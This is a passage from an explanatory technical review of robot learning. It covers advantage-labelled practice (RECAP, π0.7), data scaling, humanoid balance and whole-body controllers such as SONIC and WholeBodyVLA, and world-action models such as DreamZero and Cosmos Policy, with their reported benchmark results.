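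4. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold receive the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, the software supplies the positive label.

The advantage looks 50 steps ahead:

A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_(t+49) + V(o_(t+50)) − V(o_t)

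Here r is the reward and V is the value function's prediction. Suppose a robot making coffee reaches a point where V = −600, meaning about 12 seconds of work remain at 50 commands a second. It picks up the cup cleanly, and 50 steps later V = −500. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50, because the robot did in 50 steps what normally takes 100. If it instead fumbles the cup and V falls to −700 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 700 + 600 = −150. With a threshold of zero, the clean grasp is labeled positive and the fumble is labeled negative.

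Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded but was slow, they set it so that only 10% counted, which favoured the fastest movements.

Many reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the policy assigns to an action, which a flow-matching model does not readily provide. The label avoids this need by making training ordinary imitation with one extra input. On the same T-shirt data, a policy trained with RECAP folded far more clothes per hour than those trained with two standard alternatives, one of which gives good actions more weight and largely ignores bad ones.

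Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved failures in making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In box assembly, output fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. Each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections.

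RECAP can also remove a particular fault. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, raised its success rate to 97%. The method is still labour-intensive because people have to judge each attempt and reset the scene afterwards. The robot also explores little beyond what it already does, so it is unlikely to discover a completely different way to fold a shirt.

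### π0.7: making use of bad data

RECAP's best results came from a separate specialist model for each task. In April 2026, Ai and colleagues used the specialists' experience to train one general model, π0.7. Its training data includes π∗0.6's practice attempts, failures by older models, clumsy demonstrations, human video and web data.

Ordinary imitation would copy the clumsiness too. If 30% of the recorded grasps in some situation are fumbles, a policy that imitates everything will fumble about 30% of the time. In symbols,

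π(a | o) = Σ_m P(m | o) · π(a | o, m)

where m describes how well the recorded robot was doing and Σ adds up the cases. If the prompt includes m, the network can learn good and bad behaviour separately, and the user can ask for the good one.

π0.7's prompts state three such things: the length of the episode in steps, rounded to the nearest 500; its quality on a scale from 1 to 5; and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. One example asks the robot to peel vegetables, starting by picking up the peeler, in 8,000 steps (160 seconds at 50 commands a second), with quality 5 and no mistakes. In operation, the software always requests top quality and no mistakes, and sets the length to that of a fast episode, at the 15th percentile for the task. Parts of the prompt are missing at random during training, so the model also works with an incomplete one.

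The model has about 5 billion parameters in total. It accepts up to four camera views, each with six frames of history taken one second apart, and compresses each view's history to the size of a single image. A prediction takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one H100, a data-centre processor.

A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates the pictures, called subgoal images, that can accompany an instruction. It learned from robot recordings, human video and web images. With a subgoal image, the policy only has to find the movement that leads from the present view to the desired one. Each set of images takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100s, while the robot keeps moving. The software requests a new set every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

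Generated images help most when an instruction contradicts the training data. The robot's recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the generated images were critical to success.

Further tests support the idea behind the labels. π0.7 matched the RECAP specialists on their own tasks and was faster at varied laundry and box building. Versions trained without the quality labels, or without the data from autonomous attempts, did significantly worse on all of these tasks. Ai and colleagues also ranked their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set. Adding worse data kept improving the results when the data was labeled, but could make the robot perform worse when it wasn't.

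### Laundry on a robot that had never folded any

π0.7 also provides the strongest evidence here for cross-embodiment transfer. Nearly all of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from small, light arms on a table. The researchers tested the model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines, and for which the company had collected no laundry data. Using subgoal images, π0.7 folded a shirt successfully in 80% of trials.

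For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task on the UR5e, three times each. They averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded shirts on that robot, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model adapted its movements to the new robot. People controlling the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

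The human experts had no chance to practise and would presumably have improved, so the model's match with them is less impressive than it sounds. With only 30 human trials, the margin of error is also about 14 percentage points either way. The model's training data already included the UR5e doing other tasks, so the test, like the Open X-Embodiment experiments, does not show whether one model could control a robot absent from its data, let alone a humanoid with legs and fingers.

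Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar ones. They add that it is hard to be sure what is unseen in such a large dataset. For longer tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person had to talk the robot through each step. Those spoken instructions then became training data for a planner, and with the planner the robot did about as well without the person. This may be one of the easiest ways to teach a new task, provided the policy can already perform the individual movements.

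### Do robots have scaling laws?

Researchers have found that a language model's error falls by a predictable fraction each time they increase its data, parameters and computing power together by fixed factors. These scaling laws let companies estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. If robot models follow similar laws, improving them is largely a matter of collecting more data.

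Kadam and Parsa report that the first LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a test on eight new tasks in which LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 did with 130.

Xiaomi's results even have roughly the right shape. The failure rate was 47% with 2,500 hours of handheld data, 31% with 10,000 and 25% with 20,000. These figures fit a simple formula:

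failure rate ∝ (hours of data)^(−0.3)

Each doubling of the data cuts the remaining failures by about a fifth. Larger models also did better. Versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time.

Three data points on four tasks are weak evidence for a law. If the formula does hold, cutting failures from 25% to 1% would take about 900 million hours of recordings, or roughly 100,000 years. An extrapolation that long isn't trustworthy, but it suggests that reaching high reliability with demonstrations alone would take a very large amount of data. RECAP halved failures on some tasks with far less data, though only for one task at a time.

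More fundamentally, hours may be the wrong measure of training data. The number of homes in the data affected π0.5's performance even when the amount of data stayed the same. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of π0.7's robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on new tasks fell substantially. Removing a random 20% did much less harm. An hour in a new kitchen is evidently more useful than another hour in a familiar one, so a scaling law for robots would need some measure of variety, and researchers have not agreed on one. Kadam and Parsa complain that many do not even report their data in comparable units.

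Scores on hard tests are also still low. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks that cover areas such as precision, memory and open-ended instructions. On the August 2026 leaderboard in *XPolicyLab* (2026), which connects many robot models to the same tests, G0.5 came first with an average success rate of 14.9%, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 came second with 13.9%, and π0.5 scored 6.9%. These scores show that 100,000 hours of data has not produced a robot that can do whatever someone asks, but they do not rule out a scaling law, since a model can improve predictably and still score low.

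On balance, more data helps, and none of these experiments has found the point where it stops helping. But robotics lacks the predictability that made scaling laws useful for language models. A developer who doubles a robot dataset can expect some improvement, but how much depends on what the new recordings contain and how well their labels separate good behaviour from bad.

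## How a humanoid keeps its balance while it works

Most of the robots in those experiments had wheels or a fixed base, so they could stop moving whenever the software needed time to compute. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance during that time, or it falls over.

A simple model shows how quickly. Treat the robot's mass as a single point at height h, and let x be the horizontal distance between that point and the place where the feet push on the floor. Gravity accelerates the mass away from its support in proportion to x, so for a robot that starts at rest

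d²x/dt² = (g/h) · x, which gives x(t) = x_0 · cosh(t · √(g/h))

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows almost exponentially. If a 35-kilogram humanoid holds a 1-kilogram bottle 40 centimetres in front of it, the bottle moves the centre of mass forward by about 1 centimetre. If h is 0.7 metres and nothing corrects the shift, it grows to 1.07 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 3.3 after half a second and about 21 after a full second. π0 took in new images every half second, which is fast enough for an arm on a table but far too slow for balance.

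Walking and handling objects at the same time is called loco-manipulation, and each interferes with the other. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must lean while it reaches. If the balance controller changes the lean to keep the robot upright, it also moves the hand. Walking affects the grasp too, because a robot that stops at the wrong distance or angle may be unable to grasp the object.

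### Learning to move by copying people

The standard solution is a whole-body controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, where falls do no damage. Engineers used to write a separate reward for each skill, but a reward for walking forwards does little to teach a robot how to crouch or get up from the floor. Motion tracking replaces these rewards with the single task of copying a person's recorded movements.

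*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale at NVIDIA. The team started with about 700 hours of motion capture, which records how an actor's body parts move. Software fitted the movements to the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The team then removed movements the robot could not physically perform, such as climbing stairs when no stairs were present, which left 611 hours, or over 100 million frames.

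Each graphics processor (GPU) simulated 4,096 robots at once. The largest run used 128 GPUs for seven days, for a total of more than half a million simulated robots and about 21,000 GPU hours. Every robot tried to copy a clip, and the algorithm updated the controller about every half second of simulated time. Clips that caused many failures came up more often, up to a limit.

Most of the reward comes from terms of the form

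r = exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the distance between the robot's pose and the recorded one, and σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. If the robot's body parts are 20 centimetres off, then e² = 0.04 square metres. With σ² = 0.1, the reward is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. Halving the error to 10 centimetres raises it to 0.90, and a perfect copy earns 1. The robot therefore gets useful feedback at every step, even from a poor attempt.

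SONIC uses σ² = 0.09 for body position in general, but only 0.01 for the head, wrists and ankles, where an error of 20 centimetres gives a reward of just 0.02. Separate terms reward the robot for matching speeds and orientations, and penalties discourage jerky commands and bending joints past their limits.

The controller has no camera. It receives the next second of the target motion and a short history of its own joint angles, joint speeds, rotation and commands. Fifty times a second it outputs a target angle q* for every joint, and each motor turns its target into a torque:

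torque = K_p · (q* − q) − K_d · q̇

where q is the actual angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed stiffness and damping settings. A joint that sits exactly on its target and isn't moving produces no torque, so a joint that holds up a weight has to stay slightly off target. The targets are therefore closer to instructions about how hard to push than to positions the robot will reach. The formula also explains SONIC's emergency stop. An arm on a table can freeze safely, but a humanoid frozen in mid-step would topple like a statue. SONIC sets K_p to zero and keeps the damping, so the joints give way slowly.

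### From simulation to a real robot

Simulators get friction, weight and motor behaviour slightly wrong, and a controller can come to depend on those errors. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics at random during training. A controller that needed one exact friction value would fall in most of the simulations, so training favours movements that work across the whole range. The real robot's physical properties then only have to be within that range.

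Developers commonly vary masses, friction and the delay between a command and the motor's response. Luo and colleagues' published list omits mass and delay, but includes roughly fivefold variation in friction and shifts of up to 10 centimetres in the centre of mass. It also includes sudden pushes that change the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second, and random errors in the target motion, because a planner or human operator will sometimes send a motion the robot cannot quite perform.

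The result transferred well to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran 124 motions once each on a G1, including kicks, jumps and hip-hop, and it completed 123. The simulated robot completed all 124. The average position error rose only from 22 millimetres in simulation to 26 on the real robot, but the error at the feet rose from 29 to 54, probably because real contact with the floor is hard to simulate. The robot also kept its balance when someone dropped an 11-kilogram object on it from above head height.

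Enlarging SONIC from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised its success rate on unfamiliar kinds of motion from 98.0% to 99.6% in simulation. SONIC also beat other motion trackers by wide margins, but these had learned from different data, so the comparison is better evidence about the data than about the method. SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of simulated runs, compared with 43.0% for OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for walking. Most of that gap comes from speeds above 2 metres per second. At lower speeds, the best version of OpenHomie stayed upright 95% of the time.

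### One controller for a person and a VLA

SONIC, a controller that copies motion, accepts motion targets from several sources by translating them all into one code. One small network, called an encoder, takes robot joint angles, another takes a person's full-body pose, and a third takes only the head and hands along with a planned leg motion. Each encoder produces a "universal token", a list of 64 numbers that can each take 32 values. A shared decoder then combines the token with the state of the robot's body to produce the joint targets.

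For this to work, the same movement has to produce nearly the same token whichever encoder it came through. Training therefore includes a penalty on the difference:

‖z_robot − z_human‖²

with matching terms for the other pairs. Without this penalty and a related one, the encoders' outputs drifted eight times further apart.

A person wearing a virtual-reality headset and trackers can steer the robot while the system records the tokens and camera images. A VLA trained on those recordings learns to predict the tokens from images and instructions, so it can replace the person without any change to the decoder. The researchers connected GR00T N1.5 in this way, with 14 extra numbers for the fingers.

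| Task | Demonstrations | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 20 | 90% |
| Walk to a table and pick up a scrubber | 3,900, shared with the carrot | 20 | 95% |
| Walk to a table and pick up a carrot | 3,900, shared with the scrubber | 20 | 75% |
| Open a bin by stepping on its pedal | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Put a drill in a box and carry the box to a shelf | 300 | 10 | 70% |
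| Pick up a can, open the bin by foot and throw the can in | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |

The apple task used a simpler interface, in which the VLA predicted head and hand positions and a planner supplied the leg motion. In the other tasks, the VLA predicted whole-body tokens. On three of these, the researchers also had it predict body poses directly. Average success fell from 68% to 27%, and success on the can task fell from 60% to zero. A small error in a predicted pose can result in a posture the robot can't hold, whereas a slightly wrong token usually still decodes into a movement that resembles the training data. With 10 or 20 trials per task, the individual figures are rough, but the can task's drop from six successes to none is hard to attribute to chance.

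### Separate layers or a single network

In *LeVERB*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide the work at a different point. They argue that simple commands such as walking speed or hand position limit a humanoid to slow, careful tasks, so their vision-language layer produces a learned list of numbers, called a "latent verb", ten times a second. A controller without a camera turns each verb into joint commands 50 times a second. The vision-language layer learned from 154 motions, each rendered in 100 random variations of the scenery, and from another 460 motions that had only text descriptions.

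In simulation, LeVERB succeeded in 58.5% of trials, against 7.5% for a basic two-layer version. Xue and colleagues built the basic version by removing parts of their own system, because they found no earlier work that allowed a fair comparison. LeVERB succeeded 97% of the time on tasks that needed only language, such as "sit" or "turn left", but 42% of the time on tasks that needed vision. It reached an object in front of it in 80% of trials when the room was otherwise empty and in 50% when the room was cluttered. It walked to a chair and sat down in only 5% of trials.

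On a physical G1, Xue and colleagues replayed verbs they had recorded in simulation. The test shows that the controller works on hardware, but the robot was not responding to its camera images.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WholeBodyVLA*, went the other way and made the commands to the legs as simple as possible. Ten times a second, their VLA outputs arm positions and a short command for the lower body:

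u = [s_x, s_y, s_ψ, h*]

The first three values control forward movement, sideways movement and turning, and each can only be −1, 0 or 1. The last sets the height at which the robot should stand. The command [0, 1, 0, h*] means "keep stepping to one side at this height" until the second value returns to zero. Earlier controllers accepted any speed, and Jiang and colleagues blame this for much of the stumbling and drifting they saw. During training, they also replayed arm movements from real robot data so that the legs learned to compensate for actual reaching and lifting.

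The researchers tested the system on an AgiBot X2 humanoid, which had to pack a bag into a carton, load a box onto a cart and push a 50-kilogram cart. Each task had two parts, and most of the walking, turning and squatting came in the second. The totals below cover 75 attempts at each part.

| System | First parts | Second parts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WholeBodyVLA | 87% | 69% | 78.0% |
| WholeBodyVLA with a speed-based leg controller | 83% | 25% | 54.0% |
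| Separate navigation and handling modules | 71% | 57% | 64.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with WholeBodyVLA's leg controller | 71% | 43% | 56.7% |

Changing only the leg controller barely affected the first parts but badly hurt performance on the second, so a good VLA cannot make up for an unreliable leg controller. WholeBodyVLA's lead over OpenVLA-OFT seems to come mostly from its training data rather than a better network design. It had also learned from first-person video of people walking up to objects and from a large set of robot recordings. Without this extra training, it scored 39.3%, well below OpenVLA-OFT.

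*SENTINEL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes the boundary between the layers. One network takes the instruction and the state of the robot's body and uses flow matching to generate chunks of joint commands, with no verb, token or walking command in between. In principle, this avoids losing information at a boundary. On the real robot, a small additional network can correct each command. Wang and colleagues report stable movement in simulation and on hardware.

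SENTINEL departs only partly from the layered approach, however. Its network learned to reproduce the behavior of an existing whole-body controller, which generated the training data by copying human motions in simulation. SENTINEL also has no direct camera input, and other kinds of input must first be converted to text, so its results can't show whether a single network would beat LeVERB or WholeBodyVLA at finding and moving objects.

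Kadam and Parsa describe HAF, an August 2026 system that adapts an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) to generate leg, waist and arm commands in turn. HAF then applies reinforcement learning only to the random noise from which flow matching starts. Because that noise influences which movement the VLA produces, this step can improve the robot's choices without changing the VLA's weights.

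### The state of the art in late 2026

Layered designs remain common, and some researchers now treat the controller as a finished component. In *HuGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) to output tokens for the SONIC controller and a signal to open or close each hand. They trained first on about 1,670 hours of first-person human video and simulated robot data, then on 418 hours of recordings from real humanoids. Human video lacks joint angles, so they replayed each movement on a simulated G1 to obtain them.

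On HumanoidArena, a set of seven simulated tasks, the model's best version succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for π0.5. It opened a door in 95% of trials but completed DoubleDesk, which requires careful grasping, in only 15%. Two much smaller policies without general pretraining managed 30% and 35% on DoubleDesk, so broad training on body movement evidently does not guarantee skilful grasping.

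Liu and colleagues also tested a real G1, which had to pick up a cola bottle, walk to a bin, crouch and put the bottle inside. Trained on 110 robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 13 of 30 trials. Adding 400 demonstrations by people raised this to 18, and editing the videos to replace human arms with robot ones raised it to 20. The increase from 18 to 20 is too small to mean much, but the overall gain from 13 to 20 is probably real.

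Half of the ten remaining failures happened while the robot was picking up the bottle. The researchers saw it lose stability during the grasp and partly blame the weight of its hands. The robot worked inside a safety frame that would catch it if it fell. Overheating joints could shut it down while people were recording demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues found that the joints of the LimX OLI, a full-size humanoid, ended up an average of 4.42 degrees from the positions the upper layer had commanded. On a stationary two-armed robot, the gap was 0.65 degrees. For an arm 60 centimetres long, errors of that size at the shoulder alone would move the hand by about 4.6 and 0.7 centimetres respectively. Balance does not explain the whole difference, because the two robots have different motors. The humanoid's gap was still 2.89 degrees when the commands were hardly changing, so it can't all be due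 to delay.

Their model, HWAM, learns to predict this gap. It is a world-action model, meaning that it learns to predict future observations as well as actions. For every command a_t, it also generates s_(t+1), the body position that the robot will actually reach:

Y_t = [s_(t+1); a_t]

The model generates commands and movements together, but only the commands go to the controller. Generating both should teach it which commands lead to which movements, so that it can, for instance, command a little more reach than it needs. HWAM succeeded in 70.6% of trials at picking out sweets (compared with 62.5% for π0.5), 46.7% at putting four objects in a basket (45.0% for π0.5) and 73.3% at a mobile task with a soft toy (60.7% for π0.5).

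On the soft-toy task, predicting the body's position lowered success from 60.0% to 45.5% under a simpler training recipe. It helped only when the model was also trained to predict video from movements and movements from video; success then rose from 55.0% to 73.3%. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison on one task, so it is unclear how widely the result applies.

### Why acrobatics and races reveal little about understanding

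A humanoid that can do a backflip has motors that are strong and fast enough for the move, a controller that tolerates errors in the simulation, and the ability to recover from a bad landing. These capabilities also help it work, as WholeBodyVLA's results with the weaker leg controller show.

But in motion tracking, as with most dancing humanoids, someone else has already chosen the movements. SONIC's score also does not depend on the robot's horizontal position. Luo and colleagues counted a motion as a failure if the robot's body, hands or feet were more than 25 centimetres too high or too low. A robot that danced perfectly while drifting a metre to one side would pass, but the same drift would make it miss a shelf it was reaching for.

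A race demands more, because the robot has to follow a course and its joints and battery have to last to the end. But the goal is fixed in advance, the route is usually clear, and the robot repeats the same movement thousands of times. Running fast around a track is therefore no evidence that a robot could notice a fallen box and decide to pick it up.

The results from SONIC and LeVERB show the same divide. With SONIC as its controller, the G1 completed 99.2% of the motions it was given but only 75% of the tasks in which a VLA had to choose the motion from camera images. LeVERB also succeeded much less often on tasks that required vision. The tasks differ in other ways too, so these gaps are not exact measures of understanding, but they suggest that moving well is now easier than understanding what to do.

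A demonstration is more informative than a rehearsed backflip when the situation changes while the robot is working. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the bottle was knocked over during the grasp, and the robot still finished the job, even though this never happened in the training demonstrations for that task. A single run doesn't show how reliable the robot is.

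## Models that predict what will happen before acting

A VLA learns which commands people chose in each situation, but its training does not require it to predict how those commands will change the scene. A world model is trained to make that prediction. In its basic form, it estimates p(o_(t+1) | o_t, a_t), the probability of the next observation given the current observation and a command.

A world-action model, such as HWAM, predicts the commands too. As Kadam and Parsa write it, the model learns

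p(O_(t+1:t+k), A_t | o_t, ℓ_t)

where O_(t+1:t+k) stands for the next k observations, usually video frames.

Developers build a VLA on a network trained on captioned images, and most world-action models on a video generator. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with RT-2, a VLA that could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It had learned from web data to recognise her and from robot data to move cans. But a VLA cannot untie a shoelace if its robot data never showed that movement, whereas a video generator has probably learned from footage of people doing it.

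### From a video plan to joint prediction

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, built an early system of this kind, UniPi. It works in four steps:

1. A video generator receives the current image and the instruction, and produces a few widely spaced frames of the robot doing the task.
2. A second stage fills in the frames between them.
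3. An inverse dynamics model, a small network that infers which action leads from one image to the next, turns the frames into commands.
4. The robot carries out the whole sequence without checking its camera again.

On simulated block tasks with unfamiliar instructions, UniPi succeeded 60% of the time at placing objects and 46% at arranging them relative to each other, compared with 13% and 10% for the best alternatives. But a highly realistic video could take a minute to generate, and no robot moved in the real-world experiment. Instead, a classifier judged success from the last frame of each generated video.

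UniPi splits the problem into two factors, which its developers trained separately:

p(O, A | o, ℓ) = p(O | o, ℓ) · p(A | O, o)

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA train one network both to predict video and to infer the robot commands that would produce the motion in it, a task called inverse dynamics. They expect this to keep the commands better aligned with the video.

### DreamZero

DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and is built on the video generator Wan2.1. It uses flow matching to generate video frames and motor commands together. The robot data came from the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot unrelated to the Unitree G1 humanoid. Operators recorded about 500 hours in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, and aimed for variety instead of repeating tasks. In a smaller experiment, training on 500 varied hours gave a score of 50% on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 33% for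 500 repetitive hours.

Each DreamZero prediction covers 1.6 seconds, or 48 commands and eight video frames. Video generators that build on their own output tend to drift because each error feeds into the next prediction. DreamZero avoids this by replacing its predicted frames with real camera frames after the robot carries out each chunk of commands.

The first version took 5.7 seconds to compute those 1.6 seconds of movement. Each of its 16 denoising steps needed two passes through the network, so the researchers ran the two passes on separate processors. They also skipped steps in which the velocity had hardly changed direction, which left about four steps. With faster code and lower-precision arithmetic as well, a prediction took about 350 milliseconds.

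Cutting the four steps to one made the commands worse, because the video was still mostly noise when the model had to finalise them. In ordinary training, the video and the commands are always equally noisy, so the researchers added a final training stage, DreamZero-Flash, in which the video averages only 12.5% signal while the commands can have any noise level. On clearing a table, DreamZero scored 83% with four steps and 52% with one, while the Flash version scored 74% with one. A prediction now takes 150 milliseconds, 38 times faster than at first, so the model runs at about 7 Hz. It needs two GB200s, among NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips.

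Ye and colleagues tested the robot in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% on average, against 16.3% for the best VLA. The VLAs had learned from thousands of hours of other robot data before training on the same 500 hours. They often reached for an object regardless of the instruction, and some of their credit came from this.

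Complete successes were much rarer. On 20 unfamiliar tasks with a different arm, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. DreamZero's advantage shrank when the researchers trained every model further on particular tasks. It was clearly better at packing fruit, but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables.

Most failures began in the generated video, and the robot then accurately followed a bad plan. A better video generator should therefore improve the robot's performance. On the easy tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 50%, while a 5-billion-parameter version, which was more prone to false predictions, scored 21%.

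DreamZero can also learn from video that has no motor commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks raised its score on those tasks from 38% to 54%. Twenty minutes of video from another robot, the YAM, raised it to 55%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so the gain is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers adapted DreamZero to control the YAM itself by training it on 55 recordings of that robot, about 30 minutes of what they call play data. It could then follow instructions about objects that weren't in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots have two arms with simple grippers, which made the transfer easier. Ye and colleagues expect a humanoid with many more joints to need more play data, though it could also learn more from human video because it moves more like a person.

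### Choosing between predicted outcomes

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a model that can compare several possible futures, whereas DreamZero acts on the one future it generates. The model is a video generator with 2 billion parameters, adapted to produce, in order, an action chunk, the images that should follow, and a value that estimates how likely those images are to lead to success. The developers store the action chunk and the value as extra frames in the video sequence, so the network needs no new parts.

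To plan, the model proposes several chunks. For each one, it predicts the outcome three times and estimates the value of each predicted outcome five times, which gives 15 values. The software checks whether most of these values indicate success or failure, then averages only the values in the majority. If ten values are 0.9 and five are 0.1, the chunk scores 0.9, whereas a plain average would be 0.63. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest score.

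Demonstrations almost always succeed, so a model trained only on them cannot predict mistakes well. The planning version was therefore trained on 648 recorded robot attempts, including failures. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two hard tasks, putting sweets in a bowl and a sweet in a zip-top bag. A version that rated commands directly, without predicting images, did worse, so the predicted images seem to help. But planning takes about 5 seconds for 2 seconds of movement, so it is too slow for anything that moves quickly.

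A world model can also choose among the actions a VLA proposes. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), choosing from eight proposals raised success from 65% to 77% on 16 tasks. With new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because the VLA proposed no good actions.

### Training data and tests without a robot

World models can also produce training data. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator on recordings of a particular robot. They then gave it starting photographs and instructions, and it generated videos of the robot carrying out the instructions. An inverse dynamics model inferred the robot's commands from the videos, and the researchers trained a policy on the videos and commands.

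The team had 2,884 recordings of the GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down. From these they generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours, such as pouring water and opening a laptop. GR00T N1 averaged 43.2% on these behaviours after training on the videos, compared with 11.2% after training on the original recordings. In rooms the robot had no data from, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%. Results ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. People still had to photograph the starting scenes but did not have to demonstrate any of the new behaviours.

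A third use of world models is testing policies. The policy receives a starting image and outputs commands, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy treats those frames as its next camera images. This way, nobody has to reset a scene or repair a robot. Genie Envisioner, a robotics platform built on a video generator, includes a simulator of this kind. Kadam and Parsa warn that nobody has yet checked its results against real robots, so a policy that passes in the simulator could still fail on a real robot.

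### When the predicted video is false

Errors in generated video are especially harmful when a policy is trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model. If the video shows a cup sticking to a gripper that never closed, a reward model that scores the images will count a success, and training will make the bad grasp more likely. DreamZero's remedy of substituting real frames does not help here, because there are none.

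Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to spot such errors. They ran recorded commands through the world model and compared its video with what the camera had actually recorded. The comparison covered appearance, depth, motion and image quality, and gave a hallucination score H, where higher means less reliable. During practice, the network estimates H from the generated video and the commands, and the software reduces the reward R accordingly:

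R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

When H = 0.8, a success worth 1 counts as 0.76 with α = 0.3 and as 0.2 with α = 1. A larger α removes more false successes but also discards useful practice, and the best value differed between groups of tasks.

On three sets of LIBERO tasks, practice with this correction raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. The best rival method reached 60.9%, so most of the gain comes from practising in a world model, not from the correction. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials, which could easily be chance. The score is also only a proxy, since a video can score well on all four measures and still show something physically impossible.

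### Does prediction give better physical understanding?

The best evidence that prediction helps comes from experiments that change little else. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark et al., 2026) compared two policies with the same video generator and the same size of action expert. One generated a prediction of the future and chose commands to match it, while the other used only the generator's internal features for the present image. On three real tasks absent from the training data, the predictive policy succeeded in 80.0% of trials and the other in 13.3%. When told to put three blocks in a bowl, the policy without prediction usually placed one but never all three.

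This result can be reconciled with *Fast-WAM* (2026), which found that a model loses little by skipping video generation when it acts, provided it learned to predict video in training. Kapoor and colleagues also found almost no difference on familiar LIBERO tasks, and a gap of only 3 to 7 points on altered versions. Generating a future apparently matters most when the situation is very different from the training data, though it may not require a finished video. Their model, iWAM, gets its information about the future from a single pass through the generator and comes close to the full method's success with about a sixth of the delay.

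These experiments compare world-action models only with each other, so they do not show that such models generally outperform VLAs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares the two types in simulation. World-action models often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less, but the models differed in too many ways for the study to show that prediction was the cause.

The case for VLAs rests on language and speed. The table draws mainly on Kadam and Parsa, with π0.5's speed from Dao and colleagues.

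| | VLA | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| First trained on | Captioned images | Video |
| Learns to predict | Commands, sometimes text | Future observations and commands |
| Strengths | Following instructions, recognising things, reasoning | Motion and physical change, learning from video without commands |
| Weaknesses | Learns physics only from robot actions | Weaker reasoning, high computing cost |
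| Example of speed | π0.5: 65 ms on a consumer graphics card | DreamZero: 150 ms on two GB200s |

DreamZero is much slower than π0.5. Dao and colleagues report that DreamZero takes 3 seconds per prediction on an H100, an older data-centre chip. Ye and colleagues' figures imply about 0.6 seconds on H100s, which is still nine times slower than π0.5. DreamZero also needs 45.9 gigabytes of memory, more than the consumer card has.

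It is less certain that VLAs are better at following instructions. In Ye and colleagues' tests, it was the VLAs that ignored unfamiliar instructions, even though training on captions and questions should help a network follow them. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compared several ways of adding prediction to a VLA and found that none was best overall. The best choice depended on task length, how much the scene's appearance changed and the number of demonstrations.

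### Combining the two

Each family lacks what the other has, so many developers now combine them. π0.7 does this with subgoal images, for example. *World Pilot* (2026) argues that such images contain irrelevant detail, like texture and lighting. Its VLA instead receives a world-action model's internal forecast of the scene, along with the movement that model would make.

Dao and colleagues use a world model only in training. They ran it once over the training images and stored its internal features. A VLA with 0.8 billion parameters then learned to act and to produce similar features. The robot never runs the world model, so the VLA takes only 32 milliseconds per prediction on a consumer card. The method raised success on LIBERO from 95.3% to 97.9%. Success on simulated humanoid tasks rose from 48.2% to 50.5%, a gain about as large as the normal variation between test runs. The main teacher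 was the part of a world model that interprets images and text, not the part that generates video, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from prediction, though other kinds of world models also worked as teachers.

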